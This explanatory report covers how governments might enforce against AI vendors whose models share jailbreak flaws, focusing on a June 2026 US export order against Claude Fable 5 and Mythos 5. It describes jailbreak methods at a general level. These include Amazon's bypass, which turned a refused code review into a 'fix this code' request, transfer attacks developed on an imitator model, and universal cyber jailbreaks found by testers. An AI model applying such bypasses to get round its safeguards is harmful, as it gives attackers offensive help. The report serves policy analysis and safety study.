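# Enforcement when AI models from several vendors share the same flaw

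## What a shared flaw is and what a government can do about it

A shared flaw is a weakness that the same or nearly the same technique exposes in products from more than one vendor (the company that develops and offers a product). Security engineers have dealt with shared flaws for decades. The best-known is Spectre, a weakness in several chipmakers' processors that researchers disclosed in 2018. In AI, the flaws at issue are in the safeguards that should stop a model from giving dangerous help. Enforcement became an issue in June 2026, when a US export order over one such weakness in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took that model and the closely related Claude Mythos 5 offline, while rival companies' models stayed on sale. A government that learns of such a flaw has to decide which vendors to act against and how severely.

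### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

The AI models in this report are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Vendors then train them further to act as assistants. Vendors run most of the leading models on their own or rented computers, and users reach them over the internet, so a vendor can change a model or switch it off at any time. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

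A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Vendors train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and some check who holds an account. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Each measure sometimes fails, so vendors layer them, an approach called defence in depth. Anthropic found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Classifiers also block harmless requests, partly by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set that model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic calls this zone of deliberate over-blocking a safety margin.

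A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour or works for only a few requests. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an early universal jailbreak. Users of the first ChatGPT could add a passage of text to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sex, and get an answer the model would otherwise have refused.

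A jailbreak is called universal if it works across a wide range of requests. A universal jailbreak of one company's model may still fail completely on another's, and a narrow one may work on every model on the market. A jailbreak's danger depends on its reach and also on its capability gain, meaning how far it takes an attacker beyond what other available tools already offer. The gain is small if the jailbreak unlocks only behaviour inside the safety margin, or help that an unguarded rival model already gives.

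### Three meanings of "shared"

People who call a flaw shared can mean quite different things by it, and the remedy depends on which they mean.

When people say that models share a flaw, they often mean that one technique works on several of them. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects reports of security flaws and passes them to vendors, warned of two such techniques in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. It listed eight services as open to the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and seven as open to the second. Almost exactly the same wording worked on all of them. Each vendor can respond on its own by teaching its model or its classifiers to recognise the technique, but its fix does not protect other vendors' customers.

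Products can also share a flaw because they share a component or training method. Two companies might build assistants on the same base model, which is what a developer has after pretraining, the long first phase of training, and before any safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made two models from each of 75 small base models, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 models. Two models built on the same base broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. For models with separately trained bases, the correlation was 0.811 if the bases had the same training data and 0.779 if they did not. These two figures probably overstate how alike rival companies' products are, because all the models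 had the same safety training and had a billion parameters or fewer, far below commercial size. The result for a shared base applies more readily to commercial products, so a company that builds on someone else's model should expect to inherit most of its weak spots.

In the broadest sense, a flaw is shared when no vendor knows how to remove that class of weakness. Jailbreaking is an example. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models and their safeguards, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A different technique might work on each vendor's model, but the models would still share the weakness. A government could reasonably order vendors to block a particular technique, but they could obey an order to remove the weakness only by taking the product down.

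### Why separate companies' safeguards fail alike

Rival companies write their own code and keep their methods largely secret, but one trick can work on all their models, partly because they build much the same safeguards. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse, which is close to Anthropic's account of its own. The layers also work on the same principle. The developer shows the system examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, rather than writing a complete rule for what counts as dangerous, and the system learns an approximate boundary between them. The system can misclassify a request phrased unlike anything in the examples. Developers who use similar examples are likely to leave similar gaps.

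Experiments also suggest that models resemble each other in more than their safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). To measure how similarly two models represent text internally, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 other prompts that each model places closest to each one, and counted how much the two models' lists overlapped. When the overlap was high, strong jailbreaks of one model reliably worked on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similarity may be sufficient for jailbreaks to transfer, but it isn't necessary.

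The same researchers then deliberately made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless questions. After this training, attacks designed against the imitator worked better on the original, even though the imitator had not been trained on the original's responses to harmful requests. This weakens secrecy as a defense for vendors, because an attacker can develop attacks on a copy.

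Vendors' safeguards still differ in strength. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AISI team that attacks models, Davies said the team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some vendors' latest models and about five hours for others. He attributed the gains in resistance mainly to targeted investment by companies, and saw little sign that more capable models are more resistant by default. The same flaw can therefore take much longer to exploit in one product than in another.

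### Why nobody promises full resistance

On the day of the June order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the company suspected no vendor could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the UK tests and more recent ones support this view. The news site The Decoder reported that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. In July 2026, researchers at the networking company Cisco got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and found no model fully resistant (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

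Theory gives some reason to expect this. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any text and a policy that sorts all possible texts into forbidden and permitted. It proves that a filter which blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. Because the model can produce anything, one can find a prompt that makes it produce any given text. If a perfect filter were run on the prompt and text together, its result would show whether the text breaks the policy, so the filter would itself be the deciding algorithm. Alan Turing's work on computability implies that no such algorithm exists for policies about what a text would do, such as what happens when someone runs it as a program. Under such a policy, any filter that stops every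 forbidden text must also stop infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem does not estimate how often a filter errs in ordinary use, and it does not cover outputs of limited length, which are what real chatbots produce. For those outputs, the obstacle may be the computation that filtering requires. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some settings no efficient filter can work. For a regulator, the most useful part of Amer and colleagues' work is perhaps their advice on drafting rules. Inspecting outputs cannot exactly satisfy a rule that a system must never produce harmful output, so they recommend that the rule state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given kind of attacker.

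Safeguards can still get much better without becoming perfect. UK AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, while breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new attack. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, its Astra model refuses 91.5% of cyberattack requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A government can reasonably demand this kind of progress and use it to compare vendors.

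### What a government can do

A government's options range from a private warning to taking a product off the market. Each can be a model-specific action, which names one vendor's model, or a sector-wide action, which binds every vendor whose product has the flaw.

| Measure | Aimed at one model | Aimed at every affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Warn the vendor whose model showed the flaw | Warn all vendors whose models may have it |
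| Request a fix | Ask that vendor to block the technique | Ask each vendor to test for the technique and block it |
| Set a deadline | Give that vendor a date for the fix | Give all vendors the same date |
| Restrict access | Limit the named model to approved users | Limit every model that still has the flaw to approved users |
| Order withdrawal | Take the named model offline | Take every affected model offline until its vendor fixes it |

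Notifying every affected vendor takes little effort, and software security has an established procedure for it called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the vendors privately, gives them time to fix it during an agreed period of secrecy called the embargo, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center roughly followed this procedure for the two jailbreaks of 2025. It notified five vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published a notice on 25 April. Vendors don't have to act on a warning or even reply to it. According to the notice, various vendors had changed their services, but it includes a statement from only one of the seven, DeepSeek, which regarded the matter as an ordinary jailbreak.

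When a government requests a fix or sets a deadline, someone has to check the result. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would probably do this. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. Without such tests, a government knows only about the model in which someone demonstrated the flaw, and cannot tell which vendors a sector-wide order would bind.

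A government's stronger legal tools may apply to only one company at a time. The Commerce Department, for example, can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. The letter is quick because it addresses one company, so covering a whole industry would take a letter to each vendor. Some laws do bind many vendors at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework act and California's SB 53, and finds it too early to judge their effect. Much of what these laws require is transparency, such as published safety frameworks and incident reports, which falls short of ordering vendors to fix a particular flaw by a particular date.

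The distinction between restriction and withdrawal is also less clear in practice than in the table. The June order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A government can order a company to stop distributing an open-weight model, but copies already downloaded will keep working and will still have the flaw.

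Views differ on which models a government should act against. One view is that it should act immediately against the model in which someone has demonstrated the danger, regardless of the other models. Another is that it should apply the same order to every vendor whose product has the flaw, because all of those products expose the public to it. A third is that it should first grade how serious the flaw is, then use the grade to decide how strong the measure should be and how many models it should cover.

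## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

The June order, in force from 12 to 30 June 2026, is the best-documented case of a government acting against one vendor over a jailbreak. Officials and Anthropic agree on most of the dates but disagree about why the government issued the order and whether the company could have avoided it.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the first Mythos model in April to a small group of companies through a programme called Glasswing, which began with twelve technology and financial firms. The model could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

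Federal policy at the time was to avoid compulsory approval of new models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), President Trump first delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced releases, saying he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. On 2 June he signed a slimmer order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of this order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

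That release came a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with heavy safeguards and released Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had given notice several times and officials had not objected.

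Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding then reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. The government had therefore heard that the problem might extend beyond Anthropic before it acted, although Jassy's wider concern was the models' capabilities,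 not this particular jailbreak.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Fox Business reported that five other companies had also found a workaround. Neither outlet named the companies.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Anthropic left both models running.

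At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Reuters saw a copy, and Dawn published its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. His stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Export-control experts doubted that the law covers models used over the internet.

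US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

### The talks and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Talks at the Commerce Department followed on Monday and had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No vendor is known to be able to build those, so the two sides could reach a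 deal only if the government settled for less.

The government restored access in two steps. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July.

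The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users see a notice when a request is blocked, and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

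The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The fix closed the reported gap in Fable 5, but it probably did not keep attackers from getting this kind of help. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards. Its staff will work alongside the government's testers on these models. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It promised computing power for government research and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

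Lutnick's letter lifting the controls was based on similar commitments. The German broadcaster DW, citing a copy that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's rivals were not subject to such a letter, although the jailbreak that led to it was arguably not unique to Anthropic.

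### The disputed facts

**Whether Anthropic refused a fix.** David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to either fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who gave a similar account, saying Anthropic initially took the position that this was not a real issue and it would do nothing.

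People close to Anthropic say that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The sides also disagree about how easy Amodei was to reach. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

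In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and the company left it up until the letter came, arguing in the meantime that the jailbreak was minor. An official who thought the jailbreak was serious could easily have taken that argument for a refusal. Ninety minutes was probably too short to train and test a new classifier, so Anthropic could do little within the deadline except withdraw the model. Even if talks began early on Friday, the government waited less than a day, so it never found out whether Anthropic would have repaired the flaw if given a week.

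Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Fox Business reported that it gave users access to the full cyber capabilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to Mythos and that the requests fell within the classifiers' safety margin.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral choice.

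On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not add until its 30 June account that the model had once written code to exploit one of them. Writing such code is a step closer to an attack, even if weaker models can do it too. The public evidence still favours Anthropic on this point, because the officials quoted in the press gave no example of something the technique let users do that they could not do with other models. The officials may have had evidence that they could not publish.

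On the evening of the order, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. But by then the company had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and Amazon had told it of the finding before officials got involved. Anthropic therefore probably knew what the technique was, but it had much less information about why the government considered the technique a threat to national security.

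Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was questioned about the order in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on the basis of a phone call and said the order followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said was not required for this type of letter.

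Kessler's answers don't make clear whether CAISI tested this jailbreak before the letter went out. The letter came only about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, so any such test must have been quick. CAISI, which is part of the government, later tested both the safeguards in place when the order came and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

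### Other possible motives

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

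The administration and Anthropic had already clashed over access to Mythos. Some weeks before the order, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls. A source close to the company says Anthropic promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked, without any such threat. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

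Concern about foreign access would explain some features of the order that the jailbreak alone does not. The order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Mythos 5 was also the first model the government allowed back, for selected American organisations. If foreign access was a large part of the motive, the case is weaker evidence of how the government responds to jailbreaks alone, because rivals could have had the same weakness in their safeguards without the same trouble over customers.

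Many people also interpreted the order in light of a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department earlier in 2026. The department wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. When they failed to agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had never applied to an American business. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

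Sacks wrote that anyone linking the export controls to that dispute was wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. No public document contradicts them outright. But officials complained about trust and tone as well as the technical flaw, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to "an attitude fix". This made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government was responding to a dangerous model or to a company it found difficult.

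A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic alone received an order because of how it responded to the warning. Regulators normally treat a vendor that dismisses a warning more severely than one that acts on it, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause Fable 5. This explanation depends largely on whether Anthropic refused a fix, which is disputed, and on whether the government would have given a rival the same 90 minutes.

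### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

A comparable case was already public when the government acted. UK AISI had built a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it published its evaluation of the model on 30 April. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

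GPT-5.5 was on general sale at the time. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the institute had found the model comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities and that, unlike Mythos, anyone could use it. The US government issued no order against GPT-5.5 in the six weeks before it acted against Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan describe the action against Fable 5 as the first time the government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

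An administration official explained the difference to Axios by saying that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and so did not count as national security threats. Any model at or above that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration. The British result casts doubt on this reasoning because it put GPT-5.5 roughly level with the Mythos model of April. But the June models were newer, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The institute also ran its capability tests under controlled conditions, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that these do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get.

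The official's reasoning works best if regulation should target the underlying model, since Fable 5 contains a stronger model than GPT-5.5. If regulation should target what a jailbreak gives an attacker, GPT-5.5 is the more serious case, because its jailbreak was universal and the one reported to the government for Fable 5 was, by Anthropic's account, narrow.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, did attract government attention, and at an earlier stage. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. It had already shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and it gave them the participants' names. But OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted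 & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

GPT-5.6 still had known weaknesses when it came out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes several rounds of testing by UK AISI, which found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and a jailbroken model appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive hacking. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but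 UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These testers had advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI let them see its exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that checks for unsafe answers, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. With the strongest jailbreak found by automated testing, the model solved 10% of tasks on a hacking benchmark at first and none after OpenAI added mitigations. OpenAI also judged that the model could not attack well-defended targets on its own from start to finish. Even so, its monitoring system caught about 81% of high-risk cyber activity on a deliberately difficult set of test cases.

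Anthropic says that UK AISI also tested Fable 5 before launch and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This does not prove that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger, because Anthropic does not say in its statement how much access or time the institute had. Still, based on what was publicly known in July, the government had ordered restrictions on a model with a reported narrow jailbreak and accepted the general release of another whose testers expected to find further universal jailbreaks.

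The cases differ in ways that could justify some difference in treatment. OpenAI took GPT-5.6 to the government before release and accepted a delay, so officials had time to ask for changes without cutting off existing customers. By July, officials also had several more weeks of experience. The treatment of GPT-5.5 is harder to explain this way, because the model was already public when the institute broke its safeguards.

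### What followed

Members of both parties criticised the government's methods when Kessler testified in July. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policy increasingly came through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, and pointed to the June executive order as the framework for now. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. That warning puts pressure on companies to take part in a process that the order presents as voluntary.

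The executive order had set a deadline of 1 August for the new framework. On 4 August, officials in Washington went through a draft with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *'Baffling'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies that chose to take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary.

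By then early access was already becoming normal. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its launch and the jailbreak still came to light afterwards, though a review of this kind could have caught it earlier. The known terms of the framework cover which models are eligible for review and how long before release a developer should submit them, but not what officials should do when someone finds a jailbreak in a model already on sale, or whether they should then test its competitors.

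## The case for acting on one model

Officials who defended the June order could accept that jailbreaks sometimes get past every vendor's safeguards and still argue that the particular failure in Fable 5 called for action first.

### What the safeguard holds back

The same bypass may give an attacker much more in a strong model than in a weak one. The official who told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set was relying on this difference. Sacks said, according to Tom's Hardware, that the jailbreak got past the guardrails that separate Anthropic's consumer product from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos.

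If that is right, the modest results of Amazon's test are not very reassuring. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi, who thought the order was a serious mistake, still offers a good analogy for the argument. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worrying part is that it got out.

But thezvi doubts that any dangerous capability was released, and quotes Moussouris's public description of the test. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with planted ones, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test the patches. An attacker could compare the repaired code with the original to find the weakness, but would still have to do much of the work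 of building an attack.

The initial refusal slightly supports the officials' case. Anthropic had chosen to block the first request, and rewording it produced much of the same information, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the rewording would also unlock capabilities that only a Mythos-level model has. Anthropic's comparison with other models cannot settle this, because it reused Amazon's examples, which were easy enough for weaker models.

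thezvi proposes a better experiment. Take real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Give it to testers who do not know where the flaw is, have some of them use the technique on Fable 5 and others use the weaker models, and see who gets further. If the Fable 5 group does no better, the safeguard is still holding back the dangerous part. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, cite a White House official who said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". That could mean proof of a bypass, or proof that the bypass opened up the model's full abilities, and only the latter would answer thezvi.

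Even if the officials were right about Fable 5, a capability bar justifies singling out one company only while its rivals remain below the bar. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Reproducing known flaws is a different skill from finding unknown ones and chaining them into an attack, so these scores do not prove that the models were equally dangerous. But later that week, Quartz (2026) reported that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 on par with Mythos 5, which means Anthropic was alone above the bar for perhaps two weeks.

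### The vendor that received a warning

Sacks also argued from Anthropic's conduct, accusing the company of lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and then putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Punishment can change a vendor's decision about fixing a flaw only if the vendor knows of the flaw, and a vendor that knows and keeps selling the product has made a choice. Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, which is consistent with a sanction aimed more at Anthropic's refusal to fix the flaw than at the model.

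IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei directly during one call that he was making a bad decision.

Some critics of the order accept part of this reasoning. thezvi thinks a government needs the power to demand that a model be taken offline, and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. thezvi considers this request bad but thinks Anthropic should have complied first and argued afterwards, because a later request may be better justified and companies should already be in the habit of obeying.

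However, the strength of this argument depends on how good the warning was. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, about five hours before the letter arrived. Even with three calls in between, that was hardly enough time to resolve a technical disagreement.

The government also controls which vendors have received a warning. Since Jassy's worry extended to all the leading models, officials could have called the other laboratories on Friday too. By that evening Anthropic had said publicly that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 needed no bypass, and an official could reply that OpenAI therefore had no broken safeguard to repair. But the vulnerabilities are just as useful to an attacker whether or not the model had to be tricked into finding them. Once the other vendors know of the problem and have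 had the same time to respond, their earlier ignorance no longer justifies treating them differently.

### Speed

Testing a model's safeguards thoroughly is slow. Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent weeks and thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before it went on sale. If a government waited for equally good evidence about every leading model before it acted, it would leave a known gap open in a product that Anthropic says has hundreds of millions of users. An order against one model needs only one proven case, and officials can lift it if it proves mistaken.

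Some research on illegal markets also supports acting early. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, argue that when the rewards of an illegal trade are rising, enforcement achieves more before the market has grown than after. Jailbreaks are only loosely comparable to smuggled cigarettes, but attackers reuse techniques that others have published, so fixing a flaw before many people know about it has some value.

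Trying one known technique on other models is much quicker than a full evaluation. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had compared Amazon's results with what other public models could do. The need for speed was a reason to act against Fable 5 on Friday, but a much weaker reason to leave rival models untested the following week.

### Why a regulator might concentrate its checks

The economics of law enforcement offers a more general argument for picking a few targets, which holds even if every firm is equally guilty. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, start with the example of a tax office that has too few auditors. Each taxpayer can gain $100 by claiming a false deduction, and the penalty is $1,000. If the office audits 6% of all taxpayers, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose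 surnames begin with A to M, and audits 12% of them, their expected penalty rises to $120 and they stop cheating, while everyone else cheats as before.

The same arithmetic applies to vendors. Suppose ten firms each gain 10 by leaving a flaw unfixed, because repairs cost money and stricter filters annoy customers. The penalty is 50. If the regulator spreads its checks evenly, it has a 10% chance of catching each offender. The expected penalty is then 5, which is less than the gain, so no firm fixes the flaw. If the regulator concentrates the same checks on four firms, the chance of catching each one rises to 25% and the expected penalty to 12.5, so all four do better by fixing the flaw. The regulator loses no deterrence by ignoring the other six, because evenly spread checks didn't deter them either.

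Lando and Shavell define p* as the probability of punishment at which the benefit to society per inspector is highest. Their general result is that a regulator with too few inspectors to reach p* everywhere should apply it to as large a group as it can and leave everyone else alone. In the example, p* is 20%, the point at which the expected penalty equals the gain, so the regulator could deter five firms at most. With twice as many inspectors, it could deter all ten by checking them evenly and would have no reason to pick targets.

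Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, and his co-author Beau Kilmer showed how a small target group can grow. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains the idea with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10 and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished. The expected penalty is therefore $7.50, less than the $10 for obeying, so both break it. The enforcer then announces that it will punish Al if both offend. Al is now certain to be fined $15 if he breaks the rule, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he obeys too, and the enforcer punishes nobody. In theory, announcing an order of priority works the same way for any number of people.

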